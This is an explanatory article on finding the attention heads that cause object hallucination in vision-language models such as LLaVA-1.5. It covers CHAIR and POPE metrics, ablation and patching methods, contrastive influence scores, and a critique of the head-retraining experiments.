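# Finding the attention heads that cause object hallucination in vision-language models

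## How a vision-language model comes to name an object, and what it means for a head to cause it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also receives an image. It can caption a photograph or answer a question about it. VLMs often name things that are not in the photograph, an error called object hallucination. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, define it as generating objects that are inconsistent with the image or absent from it. They do not consider wrong counts, attributes or positions.

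Image captioning systems made this error before VLMs existed. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph that one system captioned "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," though there is no bench in it. The word "bench" suits the sentence and the kind of scene, so someone who could not see the picture would have no reason to doubt it.

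To find out where such words come from, Rohrbach and colleagues also trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then compared the captioners' mistakes with both models' predictions. In one case, a captioner added a nonexistent fork to its description of a plate of broccoli. The language model's top predictions for that word were fork, spoon and bowl, while the image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. Captioners that hallucinated more tended to make errors like the language model's.

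That finding concerns the captions, and it leaves open which part of a network puts the wrong word on top. In VLMs, which came later and have a different architecture, researchers have looked for that part among the attention heads. These are parallel units in each layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. (A token is a word or a piece of a word or, in a VLM, a piece of the image.)

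### From the image to the word

Suppose the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B writes the caption with the bench. LLaVA-1.5 is convenient for this kind of experiment because its weights are public and its design is simple, though it is small and old compared with the leading models of 2026. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from a vision encoder, a connector and a language model (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

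The vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L, takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels, cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each of the 576 patches into a vector. The connector converts these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix as its connector, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network. The language model processes the resulting sequence of 576 image tokens in the same way as text. Other VLMs compress the image much further. MiniGPT-4, for example, passes on only 32 image tokens (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024).

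The language model, Vicuna, receives the image tokens, then the tokens of the user's request, then the tokens it has already written. Here, the last token is the "a" in "sitting on a", and the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token.

To do this, the model carries a vector for each position through its 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so the vector at each position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at the "a" with a stored vector for each vocabulary token, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If the model always picks the most probable token, it writes "bench" because "bench" has the highest logit at that position. Since the logits there are computed from the final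 vector at the "a", whatever caused the hallucination must have acted through that vector.

In each layer, the attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) add to the stream. The MLP works on each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions, so anything that the 576 image tokens or the words "woman" and "sitting" contribute to the choice of "bench" has to pass through them.

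Each head computes a query vector $q$ from the current position, and a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ from every position $j$ up to and including the current one. It then forms

$$A_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad r=\sum_j A_j v_j .$$

The attention weights $A_j$ are positive, sum to one, and determine how much of each position's value vector goes into the result $r$. The constant $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, which is 128 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A head's image attention is the sum of its weights over the image tokens, and its text attention is the sum over the text tokens. Together they can total less than one because some researchers leave the fixed system text at the start of the input out of the text sum.

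Textbooks usually describe the next step as joining the results of all heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplying it by an output matrix $W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrite this step in a way that matters for everything that follows. If one cuts the output matrix into a block for each head, the product becomes a sum:

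$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix}=\sum_h W_O^{h}\,r^{h}.$$

Each head therefore adds its own vector to the residual stream. An experimenter can delete that vector without changing the other heads in the layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which allows 1,024 such deletions. A head's label usually gives its layer and number, so L11H15 is head 15 in layer 11.

Removing one of these simple additions has complicated effects. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that every later layer takes the altered stream as input, and the MLPs and normalisation steps respond to the change non-linearly. Deleting a head in layer 11 therefore changes what layers 12 to 32 add. The resulting change in the logit of "bench" combines the loss of the head's own contribution with the response of everything after it.

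### Counting hallucinated objects

To measure hallucination in captions, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIRs}=\frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

$$\text{CHAIRi}=\frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

The caption with the bench mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench. One of these three objects, the bench, is not in the image, so CHAIRi is 0.33 and CHAIRs for this caption is 1. Another system wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and scored 0 on both metrics.

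A program scores the caption by mapping its nouns to 80 object categories from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a list of synonyms that turns "player" into "person". It then checks these categories against COCO's object labels and against captions that people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both because people write "table" for a coffee table, while COCO labels only dining tables, and because people leave out objects that the labels include. The program does not count invented objects outside the 80 categories.

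CHAIR depends heavily on how much the model writes. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. When they asked for "a brief description", the share rose to 62.7% and the average length from 64 to 91. An intervention on a head can therefore lower CHAIRs by shortening captions, without making the model more faithful to the image. The measure is still in use despite this, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies the same two formulas to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

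Li and colleagues proposed an alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces the caption with yes/no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects come from three sampling schemes: random choice, the most frequent objects in the dataset, and an "adversarial" choice of objects that often occur with those in the image, such as a bench when the image shows a seated woman. The original test had 500 images with six questions each per scheme. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version with 27,000 questions across three datasets.

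The main POPE score is F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that answers "yes" to every question still scores 66.7. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions and scored 67.0 on them. Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.3 on the random questions, 86.1 on the popular ones and 84.2 on the adversarial ones.

The two tests also involve different tokens: the hallucinated token might be "bench" in a caption, but on POPE it is "yes". A head that favours "yes" whatever the question will therefore appear to cause object hallucination on POPE, even though it has no connection to benches. The models' behaviour on the two tests largely agrees, though this does not show that the same heads are responsible. Li and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4 mentioned in its captions only 5 of the 1,445 objects whose presence it had denied, and that it affirmed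 961 of the 1,034 objects it had mentioned.

### Switching a head off, or swapping its output

In the basic experiment, the researcher gives the model the photograph, the request and the words up to "sitting on a", and records the logit of "bench". The researcher then alters one head, runs the model again on the same input, and compares the two logits. Testing each head in LLaVA-1.5-7B separately takes 1,024 altered runs per input.

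The crudest alteration is zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes it as a test of necessity. In the bench example, it tests how much the model's preference for the word "bench" depends on having the head at all.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into that average and the deviation from it on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. Mean ablation therefore measures the effect of what the head added for this particular photograph and sentence. If a head adds almost the same vector in every caption, slightly favouring common nouns, zero ablation might clearly lower the score for "bench", while mean ablation would barely change it.

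Either replacement can do more than remove information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. It deletes information that later layers would have used, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing, because later layers process the replacement value as if it were meaningful, even though it may be unlike any input they received in training.

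To estimate its size, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a text-only model that had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, the loss under this best constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. So most of a typical component's apparent importance came from the replacement value. The shares may well differ in LLaVA, but a large effect from zero ablation does not by itself measure how much information a head was carrying.

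Activation patching takes the replacement from a second run of the same model. *PatchLens* (2026) describes three passes, one on each of two inputs and a third that repeats one of them with an activation copied from the other. For the bench example, the second input could be a photograph in which a woman on the phone sits on a low wall and the model correctly continues with "wall". The text is identical up to that word and both images fill 576 tokens, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The researcher copies a head's output from the wall run into the bench run. If "bench" becomes less likely relative to "wall", the head's original output contributed to the hallucination.

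One can also copy the head's output in the other direction, from the bench run into the wall run, and see whether the model now prefers "bench" for a photograph it had described correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not equivalent. Copying into the bench run tests whether the head's output was necessary for the hallucination, and copying out of it tests whether that output is sufficient to cause the hallucination elsewhere. If "bench" wins only when two heads both promote it, replacing either head's output in the bench run stops the error, but copying only one head's output into the wall run does not cause it. If either head is enough on its own, copying one head's output into the wall run causes the error, but replacing only one in the bench run does not stop it.

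The case where either head is enough does occur in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over a job when an experimenter disables the head that normally does it. This self-repair is usually incomplete. In one study they cite, other components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so only about 30% was visible to the experimenter. A small effect from disabling a head is therefore weak evidence that the head does little.

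The heads that patching can find depend on the pair of inputs. A head that responds to "sitting on a" by promoting the names of things people sit on would do the same in both runs, so swapping its output would change nothing. Zero ablation might still pick out that head, so the two methods can return different lists without either being wrong. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the replacement value, the metric and the reference data all affect the outcome.

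### Correlation, effect and function

"This head causes hallucination" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The claim that a head causes hallucination may mean only that the head's attention correlates with the error. Jiang and colleagues report a correlation of this type, though across whole layers. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, image attention is lower for hallucinated object tokens than for grounded ones, which name objects that are in the image. This may simply reflect the absence of the object, since a photograph without a bench has no bench patches to attend to. A head can also have a suspicious attention pattern without affecting hallucination. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that L31H4 in LLaVA-1.5-7B puts most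 of its attention on text yet has no influence on hallucination. They suggest that it serves general fluency.

A stronger claim is that removing the head lowers the logit of the hallucinated token. The experimenter changes only the head, so its removal must have caused the drop. A driving head is one whose removal or replacement lowers this logit. A resisting head is one whose removal makes the hallucinated answer more likely.

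Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bench" has a logit of 15.0 and "wall" 14.2. If removing a head lowers "bench" to 13.9 and leaves "wall" unchanged, the model stops hallucinating. If both fall by 1.1, the caption stays the same, and the head was supporting nouns in general. Experimenters therefore need to compare the effect on the hallucinated word with the effect on other candidate words or grounded object tokens, or with the effect of removing other heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) concludes that a head ablation "is not self-certifying evidence of a specific causal role". It adds that a badly placed intervention can ablate the wrong quantity. With good controls, ablation and patching can establish that a head contributes to a hallucination on the images and prompts tested.

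The strongest claim is that the head's normal function is to produce the error. The label "hallucination head" suggests this, but an ablation does not support it. Suppose that removing a head makes the model less likely to say "bench" for the photograph without a bench. Three different explanations would predict that result. The head might supply words that usually follow "sitting on a", in which case it helps just as much when there is a bench, and hallucination is a side effect. It might instead pass on a real visual detail, such as a horizontal edge behind the woman, that a later layer turns into the wrong word. Or it might do neither, and removing it might disrupt a later component that actually produces the word.

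*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and gives an example from zebra finches. When researchers briefly silence a song region in the bird's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so the immediate loss of song was weak evidence of what the region itself contributes.

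Patching leaves a similar gap. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that changing a behaviour by changing certain components doesn't show that those components are the mechanism, since other pathways may be equally able to produce it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind such experiments, adds that a patch may activate a parallel circuit that was inactive in the normal run.

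To establish a head's function as well as its effect, a researcher has to say what operation the head performs and derive predictions that a rival account would not share. If the head supplies words that often follow "sitting on a", its contribution to "bench" should persist when the photograph changes and disappear when the text reads "standing near a". If it passes on a misleading edge in the image, its contribution should follow the edge and disappear when the edge is painted out. On either account, the head should also promote "bench" in photographs that contain one, so removing it would make the model lose some correct words along with the false ones.

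## Switching off every head in LLaVA while it writes captions

The most direct way to look for heads that cause hallucination is to switch off each head in a model in turn. Yang and colleagues did this to the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured how much each removal lowered the probability of the objects the model had invented. They named the heads whose removal lowered it most "hallucination heads".

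### Scoring a head on a finished caption

They drew 1,500 images from COCO's training set and asked the model to describe each one in detail. They counted an object in a caption as a hallucination if COCO's labels for that image didn't include it. The labels are incomplete, so some of these objects were probably in the images.

The captions stayed fixed from then on. Suppose the model has written that a woman is sitting on a bench, but the photograph shows no bench. The researcher compares the probability of "bench" after "sitting on a" with and without a given head. If the model wrote a new caption after each removal, that caption might not include "sitting on a", and there would be nothing to compare. However, this method only measures how much removing a head changes the probability of "bench", not whether the model would have written something else.

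The influence score of a component $c$ is the average drop over all hallucinated tokens:

$$I_c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t\,:\,y_t\ \text{hallucinated}}\Big[P(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})-P_{\setminus c}(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ the request, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the caption before it, and $m$ the number of hallucinated tokens. $P$ is the probability under the intact model, and $P_{\setminus c}$ is the probability with the component removed. A score of 0.05 means that removing the component lowers the probability of a hallucinated token by five percentage points on average.

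In the second term, the head is switched off for the entire run, including at the image tokens and the earlier words of the caption. A head can therefore score highly either by adding something at the final "a" or by writing something into the vector at "sitting" that another head copies later, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Even if one run scores every object in a caption, testing 1,024 heads on 1,500 captions requires about 1.5 million runs with a head switched off. In *Intervene-All-Paths*, Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object to this amount of compute and propose a score that covers all heads in a single run. Their score takes less compute because it includes only what each head adds within its own layer, so it leaves out how later layers respond.

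### Attention compared with MLPs

Yang and colleagues first removed whole attention sublayers, each with 32 heads, and whole MLPs. On average, removing an attention sublayer lowered the probability of hallucinated objects about 3.5 times as much as removing an MLP, although attention sublayers have only half as many parameters. They concluded that hallucinations often stem from what the model attends to, and then studied individual heads.

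The conclusion is weaker because this comparison covers only hallucinated objects. Only attention brings in information from the image and the earlier words, so removing an attention sublayer could make every object less probable, real ones like "phone" as much as hallucinated ones like "bench". The factor of 3.5 would then reflect how the model names objects in general. The result is a good reason to examine the heads, but it does not rule out the MLPs. A single MLP that turns a horizontal edge into the word "bench" could easily go unnoticed in an average over 32 of them.

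### Why the score needs a contrast

Single heads raise the same problem, since a head that supports nouns in general will also get a high influence score on "bench". Yang and colleagues therefore computed the score a second time over the grounded object tokens and subtracted it. The result is the contrastive influence score:

$$I_h^{\text{contrastive}}=I_h^{\text{hallucinated}}-I_h^{\text{grounded}}$$

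The following probabilities are invented, and the effects are larger than real ones so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

| Token | Intact model | Without head A | Without head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| bench (hallucinated) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| handbag (hallucinated) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| woman (grounded) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| phone (grounded) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| cup (grounded) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

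Removing head A lowers the two hallucinated tokens by 0.06 and 0.04, so its influence score is 0.05, higher than head B's 0.03. But removing A also lowers the grounded tokens by 0.06 on average, while removing B leaves their average unchanged. The contrastive scores are therefore −0.01 for A and 0.03 for B, which ranks B above A.

Head A still supports "bench", so it is a driving head in the sense defined earlier, even though its contrastive score is negative. A head can also have a positive contrastive score without supporting any hallucinated object. If removing a head left the probabilities of "bench" and "handbag" unchanged but made the grounded objects 0.03 more probable, its contrastive score would be 0.03, the same as B's. A high contrastive score means that a head raises the probability of hallucinated objects relative to grounded ones, but both terms of the score are needed to tell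 which of the two it affects.

To test which score picks better heads, Yang and colleagues let the model write freely while they modified the top 20 heads on each list. At every new token, they added up each head's attention to text and set those weights to zero for that token only if the sum exceeded 0.4. This is milder than the ablation that produced the lists, since the head still passes on whatever it takes from the image.

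The test used COCO validation images. With no heads switched off, 51.8% of the captions contained a hallucinated object (CHAIRs). Switching off the 20 heads from the plain list lowered CHAIRs to 41.8%, and switching off the 20 from the contrastive list lowered it to 29.6%. CHAIRi fell from 13.3% to 11.0% with the plain list and 8.8% with the contrastive list, although the paper's main results give 8.0% for the contrastive list. On 500 captions, the size of the main test set, the CHAIRs figures correspond to 259, 209 and 148 captions with an error, and the gap of 61 captions between the two lists is too wide to put down to chance.

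Both lists had 20 heads and went through the same procedure, so the difference comes from which heads they contained. The plain list probably contains more heads like A. Switching off such a head makes "bench" less probable, but it also makes the true objects that might have replaced it less probable, so the model may well write "bench" anyway.

The contrast removes one confound, but "bench" and "phone" still appear at different points in the caption and follow different words. Li and colleagues found that longer descriptions contain more errors, which suggests that hallucinated objects tend to come later than grounded ones. If so, a head that matters more as the caption gets longer would get a positive contrastive score even if it had no particular connection to hallucinated objects. Comparing "bench" with "wall" at the same position, as in the patching example, would avoid this problem.

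### Shorter captions or better ones

CHAIRs also falls when a model writes less. Yang and colleagues capped the captions at 128 tokens, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. One of their examples shows a white dog with a frisbee. The original caption has 76 words and ends with a bench in the background, "possibly for spectators". With the heads deactivated, the caption has 47 words and stops before describing the background, so it can't include any invented objects there.

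This doesn't happen every time. For an image of a plate of pasta and broccoli, both captions reach the length limit. The original caption mentions two bowls and a keyboard, and says these suggest a home office. The altered caption mentions neither the bowls nor the keyboard, and describes the macaroni instead.

Human ratings also suggest a real improvement. Two PhD students and an undergraduate scored 500 responses per method on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores for fewer hallucinations. Deactivating the heads raised the average from 3.25 to 3.87 but lowered the score for fluency and descriptiveness from 3.99 to 3.85. BLEU overlap with reference captions barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8. These results don't fully separate the two explanations, because human raters also give shorter captions better hallucination scores.

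Qian and colleagues repeated the deactivation on LLaVA-1.5-7B with captions of up to 512 tokens. CHAIRs fell from 52.2% to 33.2% and CHAIRi from 14.6% to 7.5%. The effect on captions is therefore reproducible and does not depend on the lower cap.

The same procedure had almost no effect on POPE's yes/no questions. Accuracy went from 85.1% to 85.0% on the random questions and did not change on the popular and adversarial ones. Qian and colleagues have a plausible explanation. When they stopped the output tokens from attending to the image, POPE accuracy dropped by only about two points, but when they did the same to the question tokens, it fell to around 50%, which is chance level. For a yes/no question, the visual information seems to enter the text at the question, before the model has written anything. The list of hallucination heads comes from positions inside captions where the model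 is choosing a noun, so there was no strong reason to expect the same heads to decide between "yes" and "no".

These heads also matter outside captioning. When Qian and colleagues turned POPE into a multiple-choice test, deactivating the heads raised accuracy on the random questions from 72.8% to 78.5%.

### Where the heads are and how much each one does

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 20 heads with the highest contrastive scores lie mostly in the middle and late layers. The 20 with the lowest scores, which Yang and colleagues call non-hallucination heads, do too. A head's depth is therefore a poor guide to whether it promotes hallucinated or grounded objects. More likely, both groups lie there because these are the layers where single heads noticeably influence object words of any kind.

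Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, also removed single heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B and found the most sensitive ones in the middle and upper layers, most densely in the middle. They ranked heads by how much removing each one lowered the probability of hallucinated tokens, without subtracting the drop for grounded tokens. Their results support Yang and colleagues' findings on the general location of the heads, but can't confirm which individual heads are specific to hallucination.

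Single heads have small effects. Even the largest contrastive scores in LLaVA-1.5-7B are around 0.01, or one percentage point. If the model gives "bench" a probability of 0.40 and "wall" 0.35, taking 0.01 away from "bench" still leaves it ahead of "wall", so the caption still mentions a bench.

A head's average of 0.01 also doesn't show how its effect is spread across tokens. Removing the head might lower the probability of every hallucinated token by one percentage point, or it might lower one token in fifty by 50 percentage points and leave the rest unchanged. In the first case, the head has a slight effect everywhere and rarely changes the outcome. In the second, it determines a few captions by itself, and someone who wanted to know what the head does could start with those captions.

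Switching off these 20 heads removes more than 40% of the hallucinating captions, even though each head has only a small effect on its own. One reason is that many wrong words may win by a narrow margin, so small effects from 20 heads can add up to enough to change them. Another is that single ablations can understate a head's role, since later components may compensate for the loss. A third is that one error can lead to more when the model generates freely. Once it has written "bench", it may add somebody sitting on it, and Sun and colleagues describe such chains, in which a few mentioned objects lead the model to invent a conversation. Preventing the first error then prevents the ones that would have followed. The influence score doesn't measure this effect, because it is computed with the earlier words of the caption held fixed.

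The scores are also averages over a limited number of images, so Yang and colleagues checked how much the ranking of heads depends on sample size. They ranked all heads on samples of 50 to 1,000 images and compared each ranking with the one from 1,000. At 500 images the Spearman rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order, and larger samples changed little, so they conclude that 500 images are enough. They also report similar scores with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, or log probabilities instead of probabilities.

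A correlation of 0.93 sounds better than it may be. If the 500 images were among the 1,000, then half of the data was the same on both sides and part of the agreement was automatic. Suppose the two halves of the 1,000 images carry equal and independent noise. A correlation of $r$ between one half and the whole then implies a correlation of

$$2r^2-1$$

between the two halves. For $r=0.93$ this comes to 0.73. (The formula holds for ordinary correlations and only roughly for ranks.) Two research groups with 500 different images each would then get lists that agree in outline and differ in many places.

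The correlation also gives equal weight to all 1,024 heads, most of which do very little, while the interventions use only the top 20 or 30. It doesn't show how many of the top 20 would reappear in a fresh sample. Reordering the hundreds of heads with scores near zero would lower the correlation without affecting the interventions, and swapping out a few heads at the very top would barely change it. The hallucinated side of the score also rests on fewer captions than the sample size suggests. If the training images resemble the validation images, only about 260 captions in 500 contain a hallucinated object.

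### Retraining the chosen heads

Another way to test the list is to train its heads and see whether hallucination falls more than it does after training other parts of the model. Yang and colleagues took the top 30 heads and trained their query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, along with the final layer that produces the logits. They trained for 200 steps on LLaVA's own instruction data, using ordinary next-token prediction plus a penalty on the heads' attention to text.

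Training the chosen heads lowered CHAIRs from 51.8% to 35.0%, while training 30 random heads raised it to 54.4% and training all parameters raised it to 56.3%. CHAIRi fell from 13.3% to 8.7% with the chosen heads, but rose to 15.7% with the random heads and 15.6% with full training.

The comparison with random heads is more informative because the number of heads is the same. It shows that training 30 random heads in this way is not enough, but not that these particular 30 are necessary. The random heads come from all 32 layers, whereas the chosen ones cluster in the middle and late layers, where heads already have more influence on object words. A stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones.

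The comparison with full training is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues don't specify whether they kept the penalty on text attention when they trained all of the model's parameters. If they didn't, the two runs differed in their training objective as well as in which parameters were trained, and some of the 21-point gap may come from the objective.

The experiment does not verify, as they say it does, that fewer than 3% of the heads are the main cause of hallucination. After the training, 35.0% of captions still contained a hallucinated object, which is two thirds of the original rate. Training can also correct an error at a place that did not produce it. For example, training the final layer never to output "bench" would reduce the number of false benches in the captions, even if the final layer had not caused them. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination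 in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) are more careful about the 32 heads they picked out in the same model, and credit them with "leverage". That word fits these results too, because training the heads on the list lowers the hallucination rate, while training the same number of random heads does not.

Deactivating the heads found on COCO also reduced hallucination on Nocaps, a captioning dataset with objects that COCO doesn't include. Yang and colleagues report that CHAIRs fell from 43.2% to 35.6%. The drop is smaller than on COCO, but it makes it unlikely that the heads only encode patterns specific to COCO's 80 categories.

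### Other models, and fewer heads in larger ones

Yang and colleagues repeated the search in five other models and deactivated the heads they found in each. The table gives the results on COCO captions, in percent.

| Model | CHAIRs before | CHAIRs after | CHAIRi before | CHAIRi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8 | 29.6 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 40.6 | 35.2 | 13.7 | 11.7 |
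| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 28.4 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6 | 38.8 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Chameleon-30B | 38.0 | 34.8 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 23.2 | 20.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

CHAIRs fell in all six models, and it fell most, by 43%, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model on which Yang and colleagues developed the method. It fell by about 20% in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-1.5-13B, and by 8% to 13% in the other three. In Chameleon-30B, the share of object mentions that were hallucinated barely changed. Chameleon processes image and text tokens through one network from the start, so functions may be distributed differently among its heads than in LLaVA. The settings may also have suited LLaVA-1.5-7B best, since Yang and colleagues had tuned the threshold and the number of heads on that model. For MiniGPT-4 they used a threshold of 0.5 and 10 heads, which lie in the second half of the network,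 because fewer heads stood out.

Yang and colleagues also counted the salient heads in LLaVA models of three sizes. A head is salient if its contrastive score exceeds 25% of the highest score in the same model. The 7B model has 42 salient heads (4.1% of its total), the 13B model has 37 (2.3%), and the 34B model has 10 (0.3%). They suggest that larger models have more capacity to learn correct behaviour from their training data, while smaller ones fall back on the biases of the language model.

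They add that they cannot separate the effect of size from other differences, such as the underlying language model, the amount and sources of the training data, and how the model encodes images. For example, the 34B model belongs to the later LLaVA-1.6 series, which accepts images with four times as many pixels, and the extra detail might reduce hallucination at any model size.

The threshold is also a problem because it depends only on the highest-scoring head. Suppose two models each have 40 heads with a contrastive score of 0.003, plus one stronger head. If the stronger head scores 0.010, the threshold is 0.0025 and all 41 heads are salient. If it scores 0.014, the threshold rises to 0.0035 and only that head is salient. The fall from 42 salient heads to 10 could therefore mean that the 34B model has fewer heads that promote hallucinated objects, or that its top head scores further above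 the rest. Using a fixed threshold for all three models would have helped distinguish these cases, but it would have created another problem, because a model with 3,360 heads may spread across many heads an effect that a model with 1,024 concentrates in a few.

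## Shortlisting heads by falling image attention, then testing them by ablation

Yang and colleagues switched off every head in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Sandhu and colleagues studied the same model, but first used attention weights to choose which heads to switch off. They then trained only the heads they had picked, and checked whether training other heads from the same layers worked as well.

### Two steps to 32 heads

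The model described 200 COCO images, and a program based on CHAIR labelled each object in the descriptions as grounded or hallucinated. Sandhu and colleagues recorded each head's image attention at these words and ranked the heads by how far it fell at hallucinated words compared with grounded ones. A head that puts 30% of its attention on the image at a grounded "phone" and 10% at a hallucinated "bench" ranks high, while one that puts 5% there at both words ranks low despite attending less to the image.

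This step takes little extra compute because an ordinary run already produces the attention weights of all 1,024 heads. But like the contrastive influence score, it compares words at different places in the caption. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied 500 captions from the same model in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* and found that hallucinated objects become more frequent towards the end of a caption. Models also attend less to the image as their own text grows, according to work cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). A head's image attention could therefore fall at "bench" simply because the word comes late in the caption.

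In the second step, they ablated heads one at a time and measured the change in the log probability of the hallucinated tokens. They included some heads from outside the shortlist, so that a large drop in attention was not enough to get a head selected. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effect, which lie in 19 of the 32 layers. They don't report how many of the 32 heads came from outside the shortlist, which would have shown how much the attention ranking contributed.

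Log probability measures relative change, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.25 counts as much as a fall from 0.10 to 0.05. Heads that matter for words the model was unsure of therefore score higher than they would on plain probability. The sample is also small. If the 200 images resemble the later test images, about 75 to 100 of the captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on caption length.

### Heads that help with real objects too

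As described, the ablation step uses only hallucinated tokens and omits the subtraction that makes the influence score contrastive. So Head A from the invented example above, which supported both real and hallucinated objects, would pass it easily.

The attention step compares hallucinated with grounded words, but that comparison may favour the wrong heads. Some heads might attend to whichever part of the image shows the object the model is about to name. Such a head attends to the phone when the model correctly writes "phone". If the model then writes "bench" and the image contains no bench, the head's attention shifts to the text, and the large drop in image attention puts it near the top of the shortlist. If its output also makes object nouns slightly more likely wherever it attends, removing it lowers the probability of "bench", and the head reaches the final list. Removing it might lower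 the probability of "phone" far more, but the screening would not reveal this. Switching off such a head would be a mistake, because it helps the model identify objects that are in the image.

A result from a text-only model suggests that the worry is realistic. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* selected the five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered most for a copying task. On new examples, removing one of these heads lowered log probability by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.05 for other heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws matched the selected five. But after the heads' effect on an unrelated arithmetic task was subtracted, the difference from random heads was no longer clear (p = 0.078), and it was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Removing the selected heads had a real, repeatable effect on copying, but part of that effect may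 have been general disruption.

It is also unclear whether "largest effect" means the largest drop or the largest change in either direction. If it includes changes in either direction, the 32 heads may include resisting heads, whose removal makes "bench" more likely.

### Training random heads from the same layers

To test the list, Sandhu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that adjusts a model while its original weights stay fixed. They applied it only to the query, key and value projections of the 32 heads. Yang and colleagues trained only the queries and keys of their heads, which changes which tokens a head attends to. Training the values as well also changes what the head passes on. Each training example paired two captions of the same image, one written by a person for COCO and one written by the model that contained a hallucination. Sandhu and colleagues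 trained the adapter to make the human caption more likely relative to the model's.

For the control, they trained a second adapter with the same pairs and settings on 32 random heads. They excluded the selected heads and matched the number of them in each layer. On 200 images, 40.0% of the captions from the random-head adapter contained a hallucinated object, about as many as without any adapter. With the selected heads, 10.0% did. CHAIRi was 13.1% with the random heads and 5.4% with the selected ones.

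Yang and colleagues' comparison with random heads lacked this stricter control. If 32 random heads are drawn from the whole model, about 13 on average will fall in the 13 layers that contain no selected head, so a difference in depth could account for part of the result. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning in text models, uses the same kind of control for this reason. With matched layers, depth can't explain the gap between 40.0% and 10.0%.

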